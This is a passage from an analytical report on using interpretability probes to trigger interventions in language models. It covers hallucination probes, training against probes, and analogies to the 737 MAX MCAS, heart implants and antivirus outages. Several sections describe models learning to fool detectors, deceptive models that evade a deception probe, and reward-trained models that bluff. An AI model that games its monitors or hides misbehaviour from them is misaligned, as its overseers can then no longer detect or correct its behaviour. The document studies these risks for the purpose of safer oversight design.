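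Although the improved graph described the features more accurately, it was worse at predicting how the model's output would change in a test of subject-verb agreement. Swapping features implied a bigger change to the activations than the model actually made, so only running the changed model could show what it would do. Zhao and colleagues' transcoders use the same selection rule, so their graphs may well have this problem too.

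### Pictures that survive a scrambled model

Saliency maps, an older kind of explanation, highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map meant for debugging a model should change when the model does. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, either in successive layers starting from the output or in one layer at a time, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. Some popular methods failed this simple test, producing much the same map after the weights were randomized.

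*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives an example where a saliency map still shows the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of the network are randomized. The map looked convincing because the bird was in the photograph, so a person checking it by eye would have approved it despite the random weights.

Passing the test isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task and the images, so a method can fail on one dataset and pass on another. Researchers still use the test as a minimum check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

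Reasoning graphs need a similar control, because difficult text can produce unusual graphs in any model. A developer could give Llama's solutions to an unrelated model, build graphs from that model's activations and train a second classifier on them. If the second classifier found Llama's mistakes as well as the first did, Llama's graphs would mainly reflect the text. They could still be used to flag errors, but they would not justify changing a particular feature in Llama.

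### Tests before a graph may trigger a change

A graph that triggers a change to the model needs much more support than one that only sends a step to a second checker. For the multiplication feature, a reasonable set of tests would be:

1. **Fix the rule in advance.** The software chooses the feature, direction and strength on new problems without access to the answers.
2. **Predict, then intervene in the original model.** The graph has to predict the effect on later features as well as on the answer, and the prediction should hold on individual prompts and under more than one kind of ablation.
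3. **Look for an unused route.** Removing any part of the change that can't reach the output should leave most of the effect.
4. **Compare with cheaper changes.** The correction should beat altering a random active feature by the same amount, and beat having the model write the step again.
5. **Apply it to correct steps.** If it spoils none of 100, the usual 95% bound still allows a true rate of about 3%, which is roughly the break-even point for arithmetic. Showing a clear benefit would take several hundred.
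6. **Repeat the tests for each new task and model.**

Zhao and colleagues' two corrections don't yet meet the first, fourth or fifth of these requirements. Until a correction meets them, the safer automatic response to a flagged step is to have the model write the step again and to send both versions to an independent checker.

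## Hallucination probes that withhold answers and train models

A biography takes longer to check than arithmetic because someone has to look up every name and date. Language models often fill such answers with plausible but false details, called hallucinations. A probe that detected hallucinations as the model wrote would save most of the searching. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* and used them to withhold answers. Goodfire then used similar probes to decide what to reward in training.

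### A label for every name and date

Obeso and colleagues looked for false entities, such as names, dates and citations, because each one occupies a definite run of tokens. They had Claude Sonnet 4 pick out the entities in long answers and search the web for each. They labeled tokens 1 if they were in an entity that Claude couldn't confirm, and 0 otherwise.

The label means that a web search failed to confirm a detail, so an obscure but true detail can count as a hallucination. A person who independently checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In passages with planted errors, the labelling caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

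The basic probe is linear and reads a layer near the end of the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, so training gradually shifts from penalising every token to penalising only the highest score:

loss = (1 − ω)·Σ_i w_i·CE(y_i, p_i) + ω·Σ_s CE(y_s, max_{i in s} p_i)

The first sum runs over tokens and the second over entities. The weight w_i is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training.

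A stronger version also fine-tunes the model with LoRA, so training the detector changes the model it monitors. Fine-tuning alone cut Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 70.9% to 63.4%. When a penalty for changing the model's output was added, the score was 71.2% and detection was only slightly worse.

### Comparison with uncertainty measures

A model's output probabilities also give some warning of hallucinations. Perplexity is high when the model picks an unlikely token, and entropy is high when many next tokens seem plausible. Semantic entropy groups ten sampled continuations by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B.

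| Signal | AUC, long answers | False entities caught at 10% false alarms, long answers | AUC, trivia questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The probes' advantage is less certain on short answers. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy had a slightly higher AUC than the linear probe on trivia (0.94 versus 0.92). Asking the models whether their own sentences contained hallucinations worked poorly on long answers, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68.

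A LoRA probe attached to one model also detects hallucinations in text that another model wrote, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probe therefore seems to respond more to whether a claim looks false, given what its model has learned, than to any awareness in the model that it is making something up. Probes on larger models did better, which fits this interpretation. If it's right, a true statement that the model never learned could easily set off the probe.

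### The cost of saying "I don't know"

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using LoRA probes with the penalty on output changes. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with an abstention. The table below converts their published accuracies and attempt rates into numbers of answers per 100 questions. Its last two columns show how many right answers the system lost for each wrong one it avoided, first with the probe and then if it had withheld answers at random.

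| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Lost per wrong one avoided | Same, at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

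For the largest model, the system lost about one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoided. For Qwen, it lost only one for every 21, mostly because Qwen was nearly always wrong. Withholding Qwen's answers at random would have lost one right answer for every 17 wrong ones avoided.

Whether withholding answers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention scores 0. Per 100 questions, Llama-3.3-70B scores 21.2 − 54.9c without the probe and 9.6 − 9.5c with it, so the probe helps once c exceeds about 0.26. At c = 1, however, the system with the probe scores almost 0, no better than never answering. This threshold is therefore useful only in a fairly narrow range, with c between about 0.26 and 1. A stricter threshold makes the remaining answers more reliable but leaves fewer of them. Obeso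 and colleagues consider losing about half the correct answers impractical for real use.

### Correcting one claim at a time

Withholding a whole answer makes even less sense when the answer contains dozens of claims. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) collected long answers from Gemma-3-12B that contained on average about 42 claims that a web search supported and 15 that it contradicted or failed to support. If a probe wrongly flagged one true claim in ten, almost every such answer would contain a false alarm. Instead of withholding the answer, their system asks the model to reconsider each flagged claim.

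Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled about five million claims using web search, and two probes were trained on the labels. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates how likely the claim is to be false. If the estimate reaches 0.7, the model that made the claim is shown it again in a separate context and has to maintain, correct or retract it.

Two more probes grade the model's replies, one for corrections and one for retractions. Prasad and colleagues used these grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that receive a high reward. For each flagged claim, the system sampled 32 replies and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A clear, specific correction could receive up to 0.95 and a retraction about 0.6, since withdrawing a claim is easier than fixing it. Illegible replies received −0.2. A copy of Gemma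 judged whether replies were legible and specific enough.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also proposes using a model's internal signals as a training reward, but Goodfire has published more detailed results. Such rewards are attractive partly because they are cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that having Gemini check the same replies would have cost about $344,000.

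The published reward rules give a model no credit for maintaining a claim that the first detector wrongly flagged. In tests with corrections inserted into the answer, 85% of the detector's flags were right. That is far better than the misuse detectors in the base-rate example, because false claims are common, but about one flag in seven still falls on a claim that isn't false. The two grading probes were also trained only on replies about claims that Gemini had rejected, so their training data contained no examples of a model withdrawing something true. The reward could therefore teach a model to give in whenever the detector flags a claim.

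### Where the 58% comes from

Goodfire's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test prompts. It applies to the whole system, with the detector running, the model writing 32 candidate replies to each flag, and the probes helping to choose the best. Of an original 100 hallucinations, the three parts of the system removed roughly these numbers:

| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations removed |
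| --- | --- |
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10 |
| Corrections inserted early make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve flagged claims | 13 |

Training the model therefore accounts directly for only 10 of the 58. According to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, inserting replies from the untrained model already cut later hallucinations by 24.9%. Training also improved the replies, but much of the benefit comes from interrupting the model and asking it to reconsider.

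The method still fails on most of the trained model's hallucinations. The detector caught 56% of them. Of those, the model fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the model had become less useful. Its score changed by no more than one point on nine of ten standard tests, and fell from 69.2% to 67.2% on the tenth, MMLU. These tests may have missed some damage, because the original model scored much lower in their setup than in Google's published results. On MATH, for example, it scored 23.3%, compared with Google's 83.8%.

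The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce hallucinations by saying less. Inserting corrections lowered the number to 59.1. Gemini preferred the trained model's ordinary answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections caused the rest of an answer to degenerate.

### A frozen copy reads the text

During training, the model writes a reply, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the same text, and the probes score the frozen copy's activations. If the model being trained changes its own activations but writes the same words, its reward stays the same.

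The reward also carries no information about how to change the activations. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the update follows

∇J = E[A(y)·∇ log π(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes reply y, and A(y) is how far the reply's reward exceeds the average. The probe affects only A(y). Training directly against a probe would instead involve calculating which changes to the activations improve the probe's score. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, concedes in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) that this naive approach teaches a model to fool the probe.

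After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the grading probes on the trained model's own activations. Choosing the best of 32 replies with those scores gave essentially the same rates of successful corrections and retractions as using scores from the frozen copy. They made this comparison for one training run.

### Two ways to earn the same reward

A simpler scheme would subtract a penalty from an ordinary reward whenever a hallucination probe fires:

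J = E[R(y) − λ·p(y)]

R is the reward for doing the task, p is the probe's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can lower p by making fewer false claims, or by making false claims that the probe doesn't detect. A user might ask for a date the model doesn't know, and R might reward a helpful-sounding answer without checking whether it is true.

| Answer | R | p | J with λ = 0.5 | J with λ = 5 |
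| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented date, which the probe flags | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 | −3.5 |
| "I'm not sure" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Invented date, which the probe misses | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

With either penalty, an honest answer scores higher than an invention the probe detects. But an invention the probe misses scores 0.2 higher than an honest answer, however large λ is, because the penalty is the same for both. Distinguishing them requires a signal other than the probe, such as a task reward that depends on factual accuracy.

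Goodfire's method rewards good corrections instead of penalizing suspicious claims. The same ambiguity remains, because the frozen copy can give a high score to a correction that is right or to one that only looks right. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that training against a deception detector can produce either an honest model or a deceptive one that the detector misses.

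### Keep the tools for checking only

Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train on a model's final output and never on what interpretability tools show about how the model produced it. He writes that those tools are "how you figure out when the model is misbehaving", so if training makes them unreliable, developers can no longer tell when something has gone wrong.

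Critics made a similar case in replies to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a February 2026 post by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. They argued that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and can check the activations if the reasoning seems untrustworthy. But once the developer trains on the activations, a detector that finds nothing might mean either that the bad behaviour has gone or that the detector no longer works. One critic also expects companies to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, which the critic thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The critic cites OpenAI, which had to publish research to establish that training against a model's written reasoning can hide what the model is doing.

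Two smaller experiments show that an accurate reading can make a bad reward even without deception. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a linear probe could identify its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe to the reward, performance collapsed. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports that features inside a robot controller were associated with success, but choosing actions that raised those features' scores did not make the robot succeed more often.

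### Train with some tools, test with others

Nanda replies that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that an internal signal isn't obviously worse than the others. Because training tends to find the easiest solution, a probe doesn't have to be impossible to fool, as long as behaving well is easier than fooling it. He is more worried about schemes that repeatedly retrain the probe, because they may eventually leave no signal that any probe can detect. If the probe is frozen, a developer can probably train a new one afterwards. He also doubts that there is much to lose so far, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

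McGrath proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must take little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can use slow and thorough ones. He acknowledges that if all the tools rest on the same assumptions about how models represent information, they may fail together.

Goodfire measured the fall in hallucinations using Gemini, which checked facts on the web instead of reading activations. If the model had only learned to satisfy the probes, Gemini should have found as many false claims as before. This is good evidence, but not fully independent, because Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and could have passed on its own mistakes. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that training against a detector can produce honest models if the penalties for triggering the detector and for drifting from the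 original model's outputs are both strong enough.

*Drop the Act* (2026) offers further support. To reduce "reasoning theater", in which a model keeps deliberating in writing after it has settled on an answer, the study trained a probe once on the frozen original model and used it to filter samples during reinforcement learning. Theatrical reasoning became less common, and the frozen probe still separated theatrical from genuine samples perfectly on a set of coding problems (AUC 1.000).

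As with Schwarz's probes, though, a trigger can fail even when the probe ranks cases well. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a probe classified problems by whether their answers could be derived, with positive scores meaning that they could. It was right 99% of the time on one original model. The researchers then trained copies of that model by reinforcement learning. In the ten runs where the model learned to bluff, underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the threshold, while derivable ones averaged between +22 and +27. A higher threshold could have recovered much of the distinction.

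### What would settle it

The two sides disagree mainly about an empirical question. A developer could train several copies of a model for equally long, some with a frozen probe in the reward and some without. The copies without the probe are needed for comparison because Taufeeque and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning also shifts a model's internal representations. A fact-checker that supplied none of the training labels would then count each copy's false claims. The developer would also test detectors that played no part in training, including a new probe fitted to each finished model and a detector for something related, such as deliberate deception.

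| False claims | Unused detectors, compared with ordinary training | What it would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall | Work equally well | Training on a frozen probe is workable |
| Fall | Work worse | Behaviour improves, but checking it becomes harder |
| Don't fall, though the probe's score does | Either | Training has spoiled the probe |

Prasad and colleagues have reasonable evidence against the last outcome, at least for 360 training steps. They haven't yet distinguished between the other two, because the probes they tested afterwards were the same ones they had used in training. They say longer training might change the result.

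Hallucination probes are relatively easy to check because anyone can look up a factual claim such as a date. Comparing a probe's readings with outside sources would reveal whether it had become unreliable, though this takes extra work. Deception probes may have no such check, since a web search can show that a statement is false but not whether the model meant to mislead.

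## Automatic responses in aircraft, heart implants and antivirus software

Aircraft, heart implants and antivirus programs were acting on their own readings long before language models had probes. Their failures have led to official investigations, clinical trials and documented redesigns, which deployed probes mostly don't have yet. The failures had different causes. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the reading was wrong. Implanted defibrillators measured the heart rate correctly but sometimes treated a harmless fast rate as dangerous. McAfee's antivirus software mistook a harmless file for a virus and repeated the error on many computers within hours.

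### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), this would have made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some conditions outside normal flight, such as the approach to a stall. Boeing corrected the feel with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

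The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On October 29, 2018, that sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records four false activations during the six-minute flight.

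Boeing limited how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in each push, but not the total over repeated pushes. A single push was survivable. It moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, and the pilots could reverse it with switches on the control wheel. But MCAS reset when they released the switch, and if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed again from the stabilizer's new position. If the pilots undid 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer would be 1 degree out of position after the first round and 2 degrees out after the second. The third push would take it to its nose-down limit, about 4.2 degrees.

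Boeing's safety analysis underestimated the danger of a false MCAS activation. An early design allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after low-speed flight tests. It simulated a false activation only at the smaller value, and it didn't simulate repeated activations because it assumed that pilots would correct each one. It therefore classed a false activation as "major" rather than "hazardous", and the lower class didn't require a detailed fault analysis or a second sensor. A developer who tests a steering vector at one strength and deploys it at four times that strength makes much the same mistake.

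### The pilots as a backstop

Pilots could stop MCAS from moving the stabilizer by cutting power to its motor with a pair of switches. The crew flying the same Lion Air aircraft on the evening before the crash did so when the same fault set off MCAS repeatedly. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find this solution, and they landed safely.

The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew that did not know about the problem could deal with it. On November 7, 2018, it ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came four months later. The NTSB (2023), the US accident investigator, notes that Boeing had told every 737 MAX operator about MCAS by then.

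One crew's success was weak evidence that other crews would succeed. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column for most of the Lion Air flight, and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. The pilots therefore had several apparent problems to sort out while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. For the redesign, the regulator required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. Operators of AI systems who rely on a reviewer to catch a bad automatic action should ask how long the reviewer would need and how much damage the system could do in the meantime.

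The pilots' instruments gave them little help in finding the cause. The computer that passes on sensor values stops marking them as valid when it detects a broken circuit. A bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor leaves the circuit intact, so the computer sends out the wrong number marked valid. The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data, a term that also fits a probe's score on text unlike its training data. The aircraft had an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but because of a software error it worked only with an optional display, which Lion Air hadn't bought.

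### Compare, stand down, act once

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed how MCAS gets its reading and how it can respond.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors used | One | Both |
| If the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees | No check | MCAS turns off for the rest of the flight |
| Repeated pushes | Possible each time the pilot adjusts the trim | One per event, until the angle has fallen again |
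| Total movement | No overall limit | Stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone |

Boeing derived the 5.5-degree limit from the sensors' tolerances and the normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The software registers a disagreement only after it has lasted for a set time. When the two readings differ by less than the limit, the software takes the middle value of the two readings and its own previous output. If the previous output was 3 degrees and the sensors now show 3 and 8, the middle value is still 3, so a jump in one sensor has no effect. On Flight 610, the difference of 21 degrees would have turned MCAS off.

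Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. Turning MCAS off when they disagree is sensible because it matters only in manoeuvres that airliners rarely make, and the pilots get a warning light. In the terms used for probes, MCAS now fails open. Failing open would suit a monitor of answer quality, but a misuse monitor that turned off whenever two probes disagreed would let through the requests that are hard to judge. When misuse probes disagree, it is better to call a slower and more accurate detector.

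The redesigned MCAS also reverses its own adjustment when the angle of attack falls, returning the stabilizer to its earlier position or to the one the pilot has since set. Few of the interventions on language models do anything similar.

Investigators still disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) blames electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB says something, most likely a bird, struck the sensor and broke off its vane, and that the Ethiopian report left out the NTSB's evidence for this. Both agree that MCAS acted on the false reading. Comparing the sensors protects against either cause, so a designer doesn't have to predict every way a sensor might break.

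Boeing has since found a way to tell which sensor is wrong. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five monitors that check whether each sensor's behavior is physically plausible. At liftoff, for example, the vane should swing briefly to a high value, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. After a bird strike, the vane may jump to a very high value while its heater loses current. If a sensor fails a check, the software withholds its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show which side is faulty. Pilots also get a switch to silence a false stall warning.

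Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and found that the monitors would have caught every past sensor failure. The analysis is Boeing's own, and the company doesn't report how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy sensor. The new 737-10 will be the first model to carry the system. In June 2026, Boeing expected certification by the end of the year. According to the Federal Register (2025), the rest of the 737 MAX fleet must have the system or an equivalent within three years of that certification.

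### No test rig for intent

These repairs rely on checking a sensor against a known value, which probes lack. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, airlines had to test every angle-of-attack sensor by using a fixture to hold its vane at a known angle and checking the reading. Nobody can similarly set a conversation to a known level of harmful intent and check a probe's reading. Schwarz's matched pairs come closest, but people decided which request in each pair was harmful by reading the text.

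Comparing two sensors is informative because both measure the same physical angle and seldom go wrong together. Two probes trained on the same labelled prompts may both respond to chemistry vocabulary, and would then give the same wrong reading on the pharmacist's question. Engineers also know how far apart the readings of two working sensors can be, but the 5.5-degree limit has no obvious counterpart for two probes that read different layers.

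Aircraft sensors and interpretability probes also fail in different ways. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, 737s had 25 false or unexplained stall warnings around takeoff, or about one per 10 million hours. Faulty angle-of-attack sensors caused most of them. Such a sensor is nearly always right until something breaks it, but a probe that is working normally can still give wrong readings for every conversation on a certain subject. A check for sudden faults would not detect this.

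### Heart implants that act too soon

Defibrillators resemble probes more closely, because they usually err by mislabeling a correct reading. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, monitors the heart through a wire and responds when the rate stays above a threshold. It either sends a burst of rapid pulses, called antitachycardia pacing, or gives a shock. It is meant to treat fast rhythms in the heart's lower chambers that can kill within minutes. Exercise can also push the heart rate over the threshold, as can a disturbance in the upper chambers that is usually much less urgent. Doctors call treatment triggered by either of these "inappropriate therapy".

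The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether ICDs should be slower to act. The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) describes its design. All 1,500 patients had received an ICD as a precaution against sudden cardiac death, and the researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of three settings.

| Setting | Patients | 170–199 beats per minute | 200 or more |
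| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 514 | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second |
| High-rate | 500 | Don't treat | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 486 | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds, or 2.5 seconds from 250 beats |

The researchers followed the patients for an average of 1.4 years. They compared the groups using hazard ratios, which measure how fast events happen in one group relative to another. A ratio of 0.21 means patients had their first inappropriate therapy at about a fifth of the conventional group's rate.

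| Compared with conventional | First inappropriate therapy (95% interval) | Death from any cause (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-rate | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.34) | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) |
| Delayed | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.40) | 0.56 (0.30 to 1.02) |

The effect on inappropriate therapy is large and clear, but the effect on deaths is less certain. In the high-rate group, the whole confidence interval lies below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the delayed group, the interval just crosses 1, so the longer delays may have saved nobody. BMJ's *Novel ICD programming reduces mortality* (2013) reports that patients in all three groups were about equally likely to faint, which is reassuring because more fainting would be expected if the devices were waiting too long.

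The trial can't show whether the threshold or the delay matters more, because the high-rate setting changed both. It raised the threshold from 170 to 200 beats per minute and lengthened the wait at 200 from 1 second to 2.5 seconds.

### Why waiting helped

The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) notes that appropriate treatments became less common too, without any increase in harm. So the devices had often been treating rhythms of the right kind that would have stopped by themselves. To see how strongly a delay can filter out such episodes, suppose that a passing fast rhythm has a 10% chance of ending in each second.

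| Wait before treating | Episodes treated, out of 1,000 that would end on their own |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | 900 |
| 2.5 seconds | 768 |
| 12 seconds | 282 |
| 60 seconds | 2 |

At every setting, the implant still treats a rhythm that doesn't end on its own, but it does so later. The delayed setting reduced this drawback by waiting less time for more dangerous rhythms, from one minute for moderately fast rhythms to 2.5 seconds for the fastest.

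It's less clear why fewer patients died. Cardiovascular Business' *AHA* reports that the researchers suggested needless shocks damage the heart muscle, but also warned that there were few deaths in the trial. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, the pacing pulses, which had seemed gentler, may also do harm. The summary treats the findings as a hypothesis for further study. Kutyifa, Olshansky and colleagues (2014) re-examined the trial's data in *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* because the cause was still not fully understood.

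Pacing may cause harm, and steering may carry a similar risk, because designers tend to let an intervention trigger often when they consider it gentle.

### Delay in a language model

A probe-triggered system can copy the delayed setting by acting immediately on an extreme score and waiting for more evidence when the score is moderate. For example, it might stop an agent if the smoothed score exceeds 6 for 10 tokens or 1 for 500 tokens. Gemini's rolling windows and the smoothing in Claude's probe already impose short delays, but the length of those delays doesn't depend on the score.

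Waiting prevents a needless intervention only if the false alarm ends during the delay. A runner's heart may beat at 175 beats per minute for an hour, so a 60-second delay doesn't prevent needless treatment, and the ICD has to recognise exercise in some other way, such as from the pattern of the heartbeats. A delay doesn't help the pharmacist either, because the whole conversation is about drugs.

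Waiting is also riskier when the harm is brief. A dangerous heart rhythm that persists will still be there when the ICD acts, but a harmful request may take up only 50 tokens and a destructive command may take one line. Iris already fired too late in many harmful conversations, and a longer delay would make it late in more. However, an operator can hold an agent's commands while the score settles, which isn't possible with a heartbeat.

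The trial's method may be more useful to AI developers than its settings. The researchers assigned thresholds at random, rather than choosing one by how well the devices classified stored recordings. They then counted what happened to patients, including deaths from any cause, which would rise if the devices treated too much or too little. An operator could assign sessions to different thresholds at random and compare how many users finish their work. This would measure the harm from false alarms well, but it would reveal little about misses, because serious misuse is rare and the damage usually happens where the operator can't see it. Cardiologists can also judge whether a treatment was right from the electrical signal the ICD stored around it, while an operator has no recording that establishes what a user intended.

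### A virus alarm about Windows itself

Antivirus software can make the same mistake on many computers at once because they all receive the same list of threats to look for, whereas Lion Air's faulty sensor affected one aircraft and an ICD's mistake affects one patient. On April 21, 2010, the security company McAfee released update 5958 to its list. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, says that the update wrongly identified svchost.exe as malicious on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Svchost.exe is a core Windows file that runs many background services.

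The antivirus program quarantined the file, as it was supposed to do with a virus. Microsoft (2010) warned that affected computers would restart repeatedly and might crash. Others lost their network connection. McAfee had released the update at 6 a.m. Pacific time, and by early afternoon on the East Coast a thread about it on McAfee's support forum had more than 27,000 views (Krebs on Security, 2010).

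DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reports that many companies used a McAfee tool that sends updates to all their computers from one place, and that this tool seems to have spread the bad file faster. The tool couldn't undo the damage because the affected computers were no longer on the network. McAfee quickly published a corrected update and a small patch, but someone had to get them onto each disconnected machine by other means.

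These cases suggest two safeguards. An automatic response should require a separate check before it removes something that everything else depends on, even when the detector's confidence is high. It should also leave operators a way to repair the system. For example, if a probe's alarm shuts down an agent that manages a company's servers, the operator needs a way to restart those servers without the agent.

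### The same spread without a false alarm

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from another security company, CrowdStrike, sent more than 8 million Windows computers into restart loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The Hacker News (2024) explains that a new detection rule referred to 21 input values, but the program that applied the rule received only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. This time, the security software hadn't mistaken anything for an attack.

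CrowdStrike's checking program should have rejected the file, but it had a bug. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's explanation that it had tested this type of rule in March and that earlier rules of the type had caused no trouble, so it trusted the check and sent the new rules straight to customers. The company had treated the update as data, which seemed to need less testing than code.

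AI developers can easily fall into the same habit. Retraining a probe or moving its threshold can change what happens to every user within minutes, but it may look like a minor adjustment because the model stays the same. For example, the new cyber classifier on Fable 5 flagged routine coding more often.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the outage. The company's fixes included adding a check on the number of inputs, correcting the checking program, giving customers more control over when they receive updates, and staged deployment, in which a new file goes to a small group of computers first.

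### How large the first stage must be

Suppose a company has a million machines to update, and a bad update disables the tenth of them that run a certain version of Windows. Sending the update to every machine at once disables 100,000. If the company first sends it to 1,000 machines and waits an hour, about 100 fail and the company stops the release.

Errors that affect few people are harder to catch. If a share q of all users is affected, the chance that a first stage of n users includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for false alarms over many steps. If a new probe misfires only for a specialty that makes up 1 in 10,000 users, a first stage of 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of including one of those specialists. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 users. Deliberately recruiting some of the specialists is much cheaper.

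Staged release also depends on someone noticing the failure, so it works best with visible interventions. A computer that keeps restarting and a refusal that names the safeguard responsible are both hard to overlook, but a fault in hidden steering could pass through every stage without a single report.

### Watching before blocking

For decades, network security engineers have faced a version of the probe problem with intrusion prevention systems, which inspect network traffic and automatically block what looks like an attack. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), published by the US standards institute NIST, is old, and NIST has since abandoned a draft revision, but its account of errors applies to probes with little change. Scarfone and Mell write that no product can eliminate false positives and false negatives, that reducing one usually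 increases the other, and that many organisations accept more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks. Anthropic makes the same choice between the two kinds of error with its "safety margin".

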